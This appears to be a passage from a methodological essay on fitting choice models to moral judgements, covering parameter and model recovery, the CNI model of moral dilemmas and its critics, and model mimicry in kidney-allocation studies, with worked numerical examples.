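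The two simplest models each have one parameter for impatience and one for noise sensitivity. With a widely used 27-item questionnaire, the correlations between true and recovered values were only 0.33 to 0.51. With 380 items that crossed many amounts with many delays, they were 0.85 to 0.98. But an experiment with 300 items tailored to each participant gave poor recovery for the same models. Its items were designed to provoke particular effects, for instance by always making the later reward twice the earlier one. The questions therefore varied less, which probably made it easier for a change in one parameter to offset a change in another.

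Even with the 380 items, three of the more complex models had at least one parameter whose recovered values correlated with the true ones at less than 0.1. One of these was the additive utility model, although it had the best predictive score in two of the experiments and the second best in the other. It values an amount x after a delay t as x^α − λt^β, where β is a curvature parameter, not noise sensitivity. A higher α widens the gap in value between two amounts, but a lower noise sensitivity can largely cancel the effect on predicted choices. The model's parameter estimates are therefore among the least reliable guides to what lay behind people's choices.

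Ballard and colleagues also fitted each model separately to three subsets of the tailored items, all answered by the same people. Most parameters did not correlate reliably across the subsets. Parameter recovery was poor for that experiment, so imprecise estimates could explain much of this.

*The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 548 people who did five tasks on learning, effort and risk. Parameter recovery was mostly good or excellent, and the estimates were fairly stable when 115 of the participants returned two weeks later. But parameters that supposedly measured the same thing in different tasks were mostly unrelated, except for some measures of noise sensitivity. Imprecision is a weaker explanation here because the parameters were recovered well and were fairly stable. A researcher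 who estimates "harm aversion" precisely in one moral task would therefore need separate evidence that it governs the same person's choices in another.

### AllotNet's answer key

*AllotNet*, published in November 2026, applies parameter recovery on an unusually large scale. Its author is preparing a study in six languages of who should receive scarce humanitarian aid, and hopes to use the fitted model to support real allocations. Before the study had any usable human data, the author created a synthetic population of eight moral types, each with its own weights on seven criteria and its own level of noise. The mix of types differs across five regions. The author also planted biases, such as favouring one's own group. The simulated people completed 5.6 million sessions, which yielded 98 million usable choices. The author fitted the model without using the planted values.

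The fitted model ranked the seven criteria in exactly the planted order, and the proportions among its weights nearly matched the planted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means identical proportions. It sorted sessions into the eight types moderately well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it traced the planted favouritism mainly to one type. Although its weights were nearly correct, it predicted only 71% of choices, which would look mediocre in a kidney study. The author attributes this accuracy to the noise in the simulated answers.

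Rankings and cosine similarity ignore the overall size of the weights, so doubling every weight would not change them. This is useful because AllotNet has no separate noise parameter. If two types had the same planted weights but one chose with half the noise, the model would give that type weights twice as large. The successful checks therefore concern only the relative weight of each criterion, not how strongly anyone cares about the criteria.

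All eight checks on the choice model passed, but some were easy to pass:

- One check was supposed to show that a certain group of sessions gives better estimates than another. It allowed that group to do slightly worse, and the actual difference was negligible.
- The share of completed sessions fell within the range that the check accepted but outside the target in its title.
- The model exaggerated one planted difference between regions, and passed because the check set only a minimum.

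*AllotNet* discloses all three. The planted values are under embargo until August 2030 to keep them from influencing future participants, so outsiders cannot examine them yet.

The author has not trained the model on any real data. The only human answers are 206 responses from 12 people who tried out the website, and the study's rules exclude them. The real study should collect several thousand comparisons for each group of participants. The small neural network that corrects the weighted sums in AllotNet has 2,353 weights, so it would need almost 118,000 observations under a rule of thumb the author cites, which calls for 50 per weight. Recovering the parameters from 98 million choices is little evidence that a study this much smaller can pin them down. A recovery test of the planned study would have to simulate a few thousand choices per group. The author has registered a more conventional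 statistical model as a comparison for that study.

The synthetic population also closely resembles the model fitted to it. Each simulated person scores an option with a weighted sum of the criteria, plus terms for the recipient's group, then adds the kind of random error that leads to the logistic rule. AllotNet combines eight weighted sums of the same features and applies the logistic rule to the result. The differences are small and include the model's neural correction and the simulated people's option to skip a question or split the aid. *AllotNet* calls this a correctly specified test, one that cannot show what would happen if people did not add up the criteria.

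Real people may well not count each dependant equally. Suppose, as before, that a person cares only whether a patient has any dependants. If this person answered 400 questions comparing one dependant with none and 400 comparing two with one, a weighted-sum model would estimate a weight of about 0.55 per dependant, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.70. It would then predict that the person prefers a patient with four dependants to a patient with one 84% of the time, although the person is indifferent between them. The model would still pass a recovery test, because every simulated person in the test would count each dependant equally.

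## The CNI model of moral dilemmas and its untested assumption

A recovery test cannot expose a false assumption if the simulated people conform to it. Psychologists have used real answers to check one such assumption of the CNI model, a widely used model of moral dilemmas that Bertram Gawronski and four colleagues published in 2017. The model uses three numbers to describe how far people's answers depend on consequences (C), moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). To estimate these numbers from four kinds of dilemma, it must assume that each number is the same in all four.

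### Three tendencies and four dilemmas

Earlier research relied on cases like the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save five. A refusal to kill is hard to interpret, because the person may be following a norm against killing or may prefer to do nothing in any dilemma. A willingness to kill is also ambiguous, because some people might accept the killing even if it achieved very little.

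CNI studies therefore use four versions of each scenario. In one scenario, simplified here, killing a comatose patient would provide organs for five others. In two versions, a surgeon decides whether to kill the patient and take his organs, which a norm forbids. In the other two, a colleague is about to do so, and the surgeon decides whether to intervene, which the norm requires. In each pair, the organs would save the five patients' lives in one version and only relieve health problems in the other.

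| Possible action | At stake for the five | Consequences favour | Norm favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the organs | Their lives | Acting | Not acting |
| Take the organs | Health problems | Not acting | Not acting |
| Stop the colleague | Health problems | Acting | Acting |
| Stop the colleague | Their lives | Not acting | Acting |

Dilemmas in which norm and consequences agree are called congruent, and those in which they conflict are called incongruent. In the model, a person goes by the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they go by the norm with probability N. If neither decides the matter, they choose inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. Adding up the routes that lead to action gives four equations, where "greater" and "smaller" describe the benefits of acting compared with its costs:

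P(act | norm forbids, greater) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act | norm forbids, smaller) = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act | norm requires, greater) = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act | norm requires, smaller) = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6, the probabilities of acting are 0.44, 0.14, 0.79 and 0.49.

### What a good fit can test

The model has three parameters for predicting four proportions, which leaves one restriction that data could contradict. When the norm changes from forbidding action to requiring it, the probability of acting must rise by the same amount, (1 − C)N, whether the benefits are greater or smaller. In the example, both increases are 0.35 (0.79 − 0.44 and 0.49 − 0.14).

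The model usually passes this test. In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) report a good fit in 21 of their 23 published studies. But the studies could easily have missed moderate violations. If 100 people each answer six dilemmas of each kind, with probabilities like those above, the margin of error on the difference between the two increases is about 7 percentage points.

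Some violations of the invariance assumption cannot be detected even with an unlimited sample. Suppose C is 0.3, I is 0.6, and the norm against killing is stronger than the norm that requires people to prevent a killing, so that N is 0.7 when the norm forbids action and 0.3 when it requires action. The probabilities of acting are then 0.384 and 0.084 when the norm forbids action, and 0.706 and 0.406 when it requires action, an increase of 0.322 in both cases. The standard model fits these probabilities perfectly with C = 0.3, N = 0.46 and I = 0.78, which hides the difference between the norms and exaggerates the preference for inaction. If the two norm strengths are swapped, the model again fits perfectly, but with I at 0.39, which looks like a preference for action.

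As long as C is constant, the fit test cannot detect a difference in strength between the two norms, so the 21 good fits are not evidence that the norms are equally strong.

### Norms first or consequences first

The model also assumes that norms matter only when consequences have not settled the answer. A model in which norms come first makes the same predictions with different parameter values. In the example, the new N is (1 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.35, the new C is 0.3 / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.46, and I stays at 0.6. The share of answers that follow consequences is still 0.65 × 0.46 ≈ 0.3, the share that follow the norm is still 0.35, and the remaining 0.35 depend on I as before. All four probabilities are therefore unchanged.

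N is larger than C in the original order (0.5 against 0.3) but smaller in the other order (0.35 against 0.46). No number of answers to these dilemmas could show which order is right, so it makes no sense to ask whether this person responds more to norms or to consequences.

The same reversal occurs with real data. When Gawronski and colleagues refitted one of the 2017 studies, participants with few psychopathic traits had C = 0.23 and N = 0.33 with consequences first, but C = 0.31 and N = 0.25 with norms first. The researchers agree that the order is arbitrary but point out that it hardly affects comparisons between groups, because 22 of 24 comparisons were either significant under both orders or under neither. One of the two exceptions was in the refitted study, where the link between psychopathy and C was significant only with norms first.

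An AI system trained to reproduce people's answers to these four kinds of dilemma would behave the same under either order. But if a developer took C and N to be the weights people give to consequences and norms, the system they built would depend on which order the modeller happened to choose.

### The dispute over the dilemmas

The psychologists Baron and Goodwin criticised the model in 2020. They argued that a norm against doing harm is stronger than a norm requiring people to prevent it. Overruling a colleague may also hurt the colleague's feelings, provoke retaliation or weaken lines of authority. If so, switching the norm changes both the strength of the norm and the consequences.

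They also objected to the model's reliance on what they call perverse answers, which go against both the norm and the consequences in a congruent dilemma. In the worked example, people act 14% of the time when both oppose action and fail to act 21% of the time when both favour it. In the model, all these answers come from people moved by neither consequences nor norms, and I is the share of inaction among these answers: 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14) = 0.6. If nobody gave perverse answers, the data would not determine I.

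Such answers are common. In one of the 2017 studies, about 20% of answers to the transplant scenario favoured acting when the norm and the consequences both opposed it, and about 22% favoured inaction when both supported acting. Baron and Goodwin suspect that many of these participants understood the dilemma differently from the researchers. For example, health problems that call for a transplant can be serious, and some people may see little wrong with killing a comatose patient they assume will die anyway.

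Gawronski and colleagues replied that the model describes patterns of behaviour, not the mental processes behind them. Participants need only answer as if they had the intended norm in mind. As evidence that they do, the reply cited the model's good fits and the fact that N was above zero in every study, except in one group selected for high psychopathy scores. Gawronski and colleagues accepted that one norm may be stronger than the other, but said the difference between N and I reflects this.

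The calculation with unequal norms supports their last point, since the inequality did end up in I. But that number then no longer measures only a general preference for inaction. Their defence also makes the model less useful for inferring values, because if C and N merely summarise behaviour in these dilemmas, they do not show what people care about.

The researchers conceded that one of their six scenarios, about an abduction, was unsuitable. In six of the eight 2017 studies, changing the norm had no effect on answers to that scenario, and in the other two it had the opposite of the intended effect. The model still fit the data from seven of the eight studies with the scenario included. Dropping the scenario changed the statistical significance of only one of 24 comparisons between groups.

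In a rejoinder, Baron and Goodwin accepted that the model fits fairly well but pointed out that the parameter estimates of a well-fitting model can still be systematically wrong. They also wrote clearer dilemmas. In one, a health provider must choose between offering everyone a test that saves 1,000 lives and giving a randomly chosen half of its members a test that saves 1,100. Equal treatment favours the first test whether it is the existing plan or the new option, so the norm stays the same when action and inaction are swapped. Among 118 participants, fewer than 3% of answers to the congruent versions were perverse.

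With dilemmas this clear, the model has little left to estimate. If nobody answers perversely and people split evenly in the incongruent dilemmas, the fit gives C = 0.5 and N = 1 and leaves the parameter I undetermined. If the model instead places norms before consequences, the fit gives N = 0.5 and C = 1. The original scenarios yield values for all three parameters partly because they are less clear.

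### A test with a skip button

Neither side could use the original kind of data to settle whether C and N stay constant. A model with a separate C for each of the four kinds of dilemma, a separate N for each of the two kinds of norm, and a single I would have seven parameters, but the data provided only four proportions. In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer obtained more information by letting participants skip a dilemma when they were undecided. With three possible answers, the third proportion follows from the other two, so each kind of dilemma yields two free proportions, or eight across the four kinds.

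In the extended model, people can skip a dilemma only when neither consequences nor norms have determined their answer. They then skip with probability S, and otherwise choose between action and inaction as before. The probability of skipping is therefore (1 − C)(1 − N)S. If C, N and S are the same for all four kinds of dilemma, people must skip each kind equally often. For example, with C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and S = 0.1, they skip each kind 3.5% of the time. If S is constant but people skip some kinds more often than others, C and N cannot both be constant.

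The first experiment analysed 486 participants, who judged ten scenarios in all four versions. The researchers fitted a model with one value each for C, N, I and S, and another with four values of C and two of N. Several values that the original model treats as equal turned out to differ:

- N was higher for norms that require action than for norms that forbid it, by 0.16 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.27).
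- C was lower in the dilemmas where the norm required action and consequences opposed it than in each of the other three kinds, by 0.10 to 0.14.

The difference in N contradicts the assumption that the two norms are equally strong, but it is in the opposite direction from what Baron and Goodwin predicted. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that merely being asked whether to veto a plan makes people suspect something is wrong with it. They suspect that C was low in one kind of dilemma because participants who went by the consequences had to reject a refusal, a double negative that is easy to get wrong. If they are right, both differences reflect how people read the questions more than what they value.

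The larger model scored better on WAIC, an information criterion on which lower is better (9230.0 against 9435.8). A related estimate of how well each model would predict new data also favoured it, by more than five standard errors. The constant values are therefore very unlikely to be right, at least if the model's account of skipping is correct.

The same comparison is much weaker evidence for the larger model, which has eight parameters for eight free proportions. Its equations can be solved for almost any set of average answers, so those averages could contradict the model only by requiring a parameter value below 0 or above 1. When the researchers simulated data from each fitted model, neither model fully reproduced the real average answers or the variation between people, though the larger model came closer on both. The larger model can miss the averages despite its eight parameters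 because the fitting method also assumes a particular distribution of the parameters across people. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer note that some misfit is usual in large samples.

A second experiment with 1,040 participants tested whether the assumption about skipping could be the problem instead. The researchers told one group that at most 10% of responses are usually skips and another that at least 25% are. The groups skipped 4% and 13% of the dilemmas, respectively, and only S differed credibly between them, which supports interpreting S as a willingness to skip. In both groups, the eight-parameter model also beat one that kept C and N constant and let S vary between dilemmas. No model could let all three vary, because it would need 11 parameters for eight proportions.

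The paper's printed example of the materials also conflicts with the model's equation. Under the heading for dilemmas where acting has greater benefits, the example describes a vaccine that would kill 100 people and save 500, followed by the question of whether vetoing it is acceptable. A veto would lead to 400 more deaths, yet in the equation for this kind of dilemma, consequences count as a reason to veto. This may be only a labelling error in the table, but if the researchers scored the answers that way, it could have produced some of the differences in C.

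### Psychopathy and the failed assumption

The best-known result from the CNI model is that people with more psychopathic traits have a lower N and I, and usually a lower C as well. In traditional dilemmas, these people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. On the CNI account, they accept the sacrifice because they care less about the norm, and they usually care less about how many people benefit too. Their choices in traditional dilemmas, taken alone, seem to suggest that they care more about the greater good.

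Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer replicated this pattern with the four-parameter model, even though its invariance assumption failed in the same data. Psychopathy scores correlated at −0.44 with C, −0.67 with N and −0.70 with I. The eight-parameter model led to broadly similar conclusions, so the false assumption had little effect on the correlations in this dataset, though they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. Since a correlation can replicate when the assumption behind the measurement is false, replication is poor evidence for the assumption.

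Careless answering could produce the same pattern. Suppose the person with C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6 answers half of the dilemmas by tossing a coin. The probabilities of acting become 0.47, 0.32, 0.645 and 0.495. The model again fits these perfectly, with C = 0.15, N = 0.21 and I = 0.53. All three values fall, although the person's moral views have not changed.

Baron and Goodwin found some support for this kind of explanation when they reanalysed data from another CNI study. Participants with the highest psychopathy scores hardly distinguished between the two congruent dilemmas, even though norm and consequences both favour action in one and both oppose it in the other. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that people with higher scores also spent less time on the task. Gawronski and colleagues agree that inattention can distort results and say that they generally include attention checks.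 They add that some of the associations seem to reflect a poor grasp of society's standards, while others seem to reflect knowing those standards but not caring much about them. Low values of C and N are compatible with all of these explanations.

### Adding conflict to the model

In the original model, people never feel torn. Whenever consequences determine an answer, norms have no influence, even if the two conflict. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, propose a Conflict model in which a person facing an incongruent dilemma notices the conflict with probability Con. People who notice it resolve it with probability Res, and if they do, they favour consequences with probability C / (C + N) and the norm otherwise. If they can't resolve it, they skip the dilemma. People who notice no conflict decide as in the original model, as does everyone in congruent dilemmas.

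Suppose C is 0.3, N is 0.5, Con is 0.4 and Res is 0.8. The person then skips 8% of incongruent dilemmas because of unresolved conflict (0.4 × 0.2). When they do resolve a conflict, they favour consequences 37.5% of the time. The earlier eight-parameter model doesn't include skipping caused by conflict. If people skip incongruent dilemmas more often because they feel torn, that model can account for this only by lowering C or N for those dilemmas. Conflict may therefore explain some of the differences found with the skip button. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because C and N still varied strongly between dilemmas when the researchers fitted the Conflict model.

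The researchers also rewrote the scenarios to answer some of Baron and Goodwin's objections. An assistant had now set up the action, believing the participant wanted it, and the participant could reverse it, so participants no longer had to overrule a colleague or a superior. Every sacrifice now took one life, and the larger benefit was always five lives saved. Participants gave fewer perverse answers than in published CNI studies.

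In the first experiment, 787 people judged 12 scenarios in each of two sessions a week apart. The victim's death was the means of saving the others in one session and a side effect in the other. Participants also read arguments between two fictional participants and chose whose work deserved approval. The researchers used these choices to identify four groups: 426 people who consistently rejected the sacrifice, 171 who consistently accepted it, 82 who accepted it only as a side effect, and 108 with no strong leaning. This last group was unusual in regarding costly help to strangers as a duty. The Conflict model predicted answers better than the earlier models, and did best when each group had its own average parameters.

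Two further experiments tested whether the new parameters measure what their names suggest. In a preregistered study of 1,013 people, instructions that discouraged skipping raised Res, as predicted, and had no credible effect on Con. Participants also rated how torn they felt after each dilemma on a seven-point scale. Ratings were about two points higher for incongruent dilemmas than for congruent ones, so the scoring problem suggested by the earlier vaccine example is unlikely in this study. People with a higher Con tended to report a larger difference, but the correlation was only 0.34 in the group encouraged to skip and 0.13 in the group discouraged from skipping, so Con is a weak measure of how conflicted a particular person feels.

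The last experiment gave 308 people the option to skip and required another 297 to choose between action and inaction. The original CNI model failed to reproduce even the average answers of the people who had to choose, although the researchers allowed it separate values of C and N for deaths as means and deaths as side effects. The Conflict model reproduced the average answers of the people who could skip, but not all of the variation between them. The two models described different data, so these results don't compare them directly, but they show that the original model can fail in its own two-answer format when the scenarios change.

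People who could skip were also more confident in the answers they gave. In incongruent dilemmas, those who chose action without a skip option felt torn about as often as they felt confident, while among those who had the option, confidence was more common by 12 percentage points. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer conclude that the usual format forces conflicted people to choose. Average confidence may have risen only because the most conflicted people skipped, not because the option made anyone more certain. Either way, a survey for AI training that offers only two answers will record some undecided people's choices as preferences.

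The Conflict model still relies on invariance assumptions. Con, Res, S and I each keep one value across all the dilemmas they apply to. The researchers tried several versions and reported the best one, which again sets some of the values of C equal. It has 14 parameters for 16 free proportions, so the average answers are only a weak test of it, though it also beat its rivals with new participants in the second experiment. People skip a dilemma because of unresolved conflict with probability Con × (1 − Res), and many pairs of values give the same product. The model therefore depends heavily on its rule for how people resolve conflicts to separate Con from Res.

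That rule also makes it matter whether the model puts consequences or norms first. With consequences first, C = 0.3 and N = 0.5, people resolve 37.5% of conflicts in favour of consequences. With norms first and the equivalent values, C = 0.46 and N = 0.35, they do so 57% of the time. Because the two orders can predict different answers, data could in principle favour one of them, but only if people resolve conflicts in proportion to C and N.

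## When different models predict the same choices

The CNI model fits people's answers equally well whether consequences or norms come first. This is an example of model mimicry, in which one model can fit choices that a different model produced. Mimicry puts the formula itself in doubt, which makes it a separate problem from uncertain parameters, where a researcher may have the right formula but be unable to tell a large weight from a low level of noise.

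How closely two models' predictions match depends on the questions. Some people may tally, counting how many features favour each patient and ignoring the size of the differences. If every feature in the questions has only two values, such as some dependants or none, a person who tallies chooses exactly like someone who adds up the features with equal weights.

With three values per feature, tallying and an equally weighted sum can differ, but not by much. One of the kidney studies that Cousins and colleagues used had four features with three values each. For two patients drawn at random from that design, the rules never favour opposite patients, but in about 15% of comparisons one rule gives a tie and the other doesn't. If a person always followed the tally and tossed a coin when it was tied, a tallying model would predict 88% of their choices and the equally weighted sum 86%.

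### Why flexible models fit better

Fitting adjusts a model's parameters to all the choices in the data, including mistakes and random choices. A flexible model, one that can produce many different patterns of choices, can match these more closely than a rigid one, so it may fit better even when the rigid model generated the data. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) gives the extreme example of a model with one parameter per choice, which fits the data perfectly but cannot predict the next choice.

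The two most common corrections are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the highest probability the model can give to the observed choices. Lower scores are better. With 300 choices, an extra parameter has to raise ln L by more than 1 to improve the AIC and by more than about 2.9 to improve the BIC.

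Both criteria count parameters but don't account for how the formula uses them. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, use two formulas for the chance of remembering something after a time t: (b + t)^−a and (1 + bt)^−a. Each has two parameters, so the penalties are equal and the formula that fits the data better gets the better score, even if it fits better only because it can produce more curve shapes.

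Cross-validation deals with overfitting more directly by scoring each model on choices held out from fitting, so a model that has fitted noise in the data scores worse. But if two models make the same predictions for the kind of questions asked, testing them on more held-out choices from those questions will not show which model is better.

*Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2018) points out that cross-validation can also favor a simple model only slightly even when that model is exactly right. Suppose one model says that a person is indifferent between two patients and picks each with probability 0.5. A rival model allows any probability and initially treats them all as equally likely. The person's answers then split exactly evenly. If each model predicts every answer from all the others, the indifference model gives the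 answers a combined probability less than 2.72 times as high as the rival does, whether there are ten answers or ten million, because the rival soon learns to predict probabilities close to 0.5 as well. Similarly, a neural network that matches a weighted sum on held-out choices may have learned the weighted sum.

### Model recovery

Before comparing models on real choices, a researcher can check whether the comparison is able to find the right one. Model recovery does this with simulated people:

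1. Simulate choices from one candidate model, as in parameter recovery.
2. Fit every candidate to these choices and note which one wins under the criterion planned for the real data.
3. Repeat this many times, and then do the same for each of the other candidates.
4. Enter the results in a confusion matrix, with a row for each model that produced choices and a column for each model that won.

Suppose a test with 100 simulated people of each kind gives these counts:

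| Choices produced by | Weighted sum wins | Tallying wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90 | 10 |
| Tallying | 40 | 60 |

The rows show that the comparison correctly identifies 90% of the people who use a weighted sum but only 60% of those who tally. The columns show how often the winning model was the one the person used. The weighted sum won 130 times and was correct in 90 of those cases, or 69%. Tallying won 70 times and was correct in 60, or 86%, so a win for tallying is more reliable even though the comparison misses many people who tally.

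The column percentages assume that people who use a weighted sum and people who tally are equally common. If 80% of people used a weighted sum, a win for that model would be correct 90% of the time, and a win for tallying would be correct only 60% of the time.

Wilson and Collins simulated data from five models of how people choose between two slot machines, then used the BIC, which penalizes extra parameters, to pick the best model for each data set. The simplest model presses buttons at random, and the most complex combines learning from rewards with a habit of repeating earlier choices. The BIC picked the random model every time that model had produced the data, but it also picked it for data from other models, so those picks were right only 54% of the time. It picked the complex model for only 30% of the data sets that model had produced, but when it did pick that model, it was right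 97% of the time. When choices are noisy, a complex model's extra parameters often improve the fit by less than their penalty. The models were much easier to tell apart when the simulations had less noise, so a recovery test on unrealistically consistent people would overstate how well the models can be distinguished.

Published recovery tests have had mixed results. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* compares 12 models of how people revise their beliefs, and nearly all of them, including the two winners, were distinguishable in simulations. *Social conformity is a heuristic when individual risky decision-making is disrupted* reports that its four models of risky choice were hard to distinguish, although the parameter estimates of its main model were robust. A study can therefore estimate a model's parameters well without being able to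 show that the model is the right one.

Even a perfect confusion matrix covers only the models included in the comparison. If people use a rule that is not on the list, one of the listed models will still fit the data best.

### Judging one difference in fit

A confusion matrix shows how often a comparison picks the correct model. *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2004) proposes using a parametric bootstrap to interpret the difference in fit in a single data set. The researcher simulates many data sets from model A, fits both models to each, and records how much better one fits than the other. The researcher then does the same with data sets simulated from model B. The difference in the real data is evidence for whichever model more often produces a difference of that size.

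Suppose a flexible model fits a person's choices better than a weighted sum by 2 units of log-likelihood. In the simulations, the flexible model's lead averages 3 units when the weighted sum is true, with a standard deviation of 1.5. When the flexible model is true, its lead averages 10 units, with a standard deviation of 4. If both sets of simulated leads follow a bell curve, a lead of 2 is about 16 times as likely under the weighted sum. The flexible model fits better, but by less than it would if it were true. When the two sets overlap heavily, the data cannot show which model is true.

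The method has two versions. The data-informed version resamples the real choices, fits each model to the resampled data and simulates from the fitted values. The data-uninformed version draws parameter values from a range fixed in advance. Schultheis and Naidu compared the two versions on three memory formulas under 54 combinations of noise, sample size and other conditions. The data-informed version rarely did better than choosing the best-fitting model, and often did worse. Only the data-uninformed version corrected for flexibility.

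That result may overstate how well the uninformed version performs. The researchers drew the parameters for both the test data and the uninformed version uniformly from the same fixed ranges. Nobody knows how these parameters are distributed among real people.

The method also extends to more than two models, which a study with a dozen candidates needs. The researcher fits every model to each simulated data set and lists how well each one fits. In the simplest variant, the researcher then finds the ten simulated data sets whose lists are closest to the list for the real data, and chooses the model that generated most of them.

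### Eleven rivals for the kidney data

Cousins and colleagues designed their kidney model to capture the shortcuts people take. First, a curve learned from the person's choices converts each feature into points. The curve may climb steadily, flatten out or jump at a threshold, and the curve for one feature may depend on the value of another. The model then adds up each patient's points and turns the difference between the totals into a choice, for example with the logistic rule.

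The researchers derived this form from a few axioms. One is that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference. Another is that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C. The two-stage model can match any ordinary weighted sum, because it becomes one when every curve is a straight line.

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 55 real participants from two studies and to five simulated people who followed known rules. They fitted on a random 70% of each person's choices, tested on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives average accuracy for one version of their model and most of its rivals.

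| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Support vector machine | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 89% | 88% | Not run |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Sum of smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
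| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network for scores | 90% | 78% | 77% |

On real choices, the top four models are within two points of each other. The support vector machine used here is also a weighted sum and differs from logistic regression mainly in how the computer finds the weights. The drift-diffusion model describes a process in time, in which evidence for the two patients accumulates until it reaches a boundary on one side. If the boundaries are at a and −a, the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, and the evidence drifts towards patient A at rate v, the simplest version gives:

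P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−2av)

If the drift is a weighted sum of the differences between the patients, as in Cousins and colleagues' version, the drift-diffusion model's choice probabilities are exactly those of the logistic choice rule, with each weight multiplied by 2a. The two models therefore predict the same choices.

Some larger gaps in the table also provide little evidence about how people decide. Logistic regression and the last model share a choice rule and differ only in how they compute a patient's score, yet in Study Two they are 11 points apart. The neural network probably had too few choices to learn from, since each participant supplied only about 330.

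### Two points of accuracy

Because the researchers wrote the simulated people's rules, they could check whether the two-stage model found them. One simulated person gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependants, and a point to each patient who had waited more than six years. The person then added random noise to the difference in points and chose whichever patient came out ahead. With a one-point lead, the person chose the leader 84% of the time, and with equal points they chose at random, so no model could predict close to 100% of the choices.

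The two-stage model recovered the thresholds for dependants and waiting time and predicted 76% of this person's choices. The weighted sum, which has no thresholds, predicted 74%, and a decision tree predicted 68%. Judging by accuracy alone, a researcher would have had little reason to prefer the two-stage model, which was the right kind, to the weighted sum.

Each test set had 300 choices. At an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 300), or 2.5 percentage points. If each model had its own test set, the standard error of the gap between two models' accuracies would be about 3.5 points, so a gap of two points could easily be due to chance.

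A paired comparison is more precise. When both models are tested on the same 300 choices, only the choices on which their predictions differ can separate them. If they differ on 30, a gap of two points means that the two-stage model is right on 18 and the weighted sum on 12. The standard error of the gap falls to about 1.8 points, which is still nearly as large as the gap.

Repeating the split 20 times averages out the luck of any one split. The resulting 6,000 test choices are not independent, however, because every split divides the same 1,000 choices, and two test sets share about 90 on average. At best, the result is roughly as precise as a single test on all 1,000 choices. The standard error of the gap would then be about one point, again assuming that the models differ on a tenth of the choices. For a simulated person, it is easy to generate 4,000 new test choices, which would halve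 that error.

The evidence across all five simulated people is better, with the two-stage model averaging 89% and the weighted sum 85%. But no simulated person used a plain weighted sum, so the test covers only part of a confusion matrix. It measures how the models perform on people who use shortcuts, but not how often the two-stage model would find shortcuts in people who use none.

For real participants, the gain in accuracy mostly disappears. Cousins and colleagues report that their two-stage model and the weighted sum were comparable for everyone in both studies. They illustrate the two-stage model's advantage with one participant, for whom a patient's first dependant seemed to matter much more than the second. Years of life seemed to matter to this person only when a patient had no dependants. The two-stage model predicted 78% of their choices and the weighted sum 76%, a difference of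 two or three choices if they had about 115 test choices, the average for that study. The learned curves are a plausible hypothesis about this person, which new questions could test.

### Questions that separate the models

When models agree on most questions, looking for questions on which they disagree is a more efficient way to choose between them than asking random ones. Suppose patient B would gain two more years of life than patient A and has waited one year longer, but A has more dependants. The table shows how often three kinds of people would choose A. The first gives a weight of 0.6 to each dependant and 0.1 to each year gained or waited. The second gives years the same weight but gives 1.2 to any patient with dependants, however many. The third counts the features in each patient's favour and picks the patient with more of them 80% of the time.

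| Chooser | A has 2 dependants, B has 1 | A has 5, B has 1 | A has 1, B has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 57% | 89% | 57% |
| Threshold | 43% | 43% | 71% |
| Tallying | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Changing the weights would change the percentages but not the pattern. Only the weighted-sum chooser responds to the size of the gap in dependants, and only the threshold chooser treats the step from none to one differently from the step from one to two. With ten questions like those in the middle column and a cut-off of six choices for A, a researcher could tell this weighted-sum chooser from this tallier more than 99% of the time. Wilson and Collins advise designing experiments so that such a pattern is visible in the raw choices before anyone fits a model.

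Tallying also leaves a trace that no scoring model can reproduce:

- Patient X has two dependants, would gain one decade of life and has waited two years.
- Patient Y has one dependant, would gain three decades and has not waited.
- Patient Z has no dependants, would gain two decades and has waited four years.

A tallier prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each time by two features to one. A model that gives each patient a single score cannot produce this cycle, and that includes the two-stage model as Cousins and colleagues fitted it. This may be why their model did no better than the weighted sum for the one simulated person who used a pure tally. They acknowledge that real people sometimes violate the consistency their axioms require.

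An experiment outside ethics shows how a new design can distinguish between models that reproduce the same behaviour. In *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025), people collected sets of tokens and chose at each turn which set to work on. They tended to stick with a set they had nearly finished, even when another had become much easier to complete. Three models reproduced this pattern. The first estimated how long each set would take to finish. The second valued a set by the fraction already complete, combined with the recent rate of progress. The third combined estimates of future progress with a tendency to stick with sets that had already progressed.

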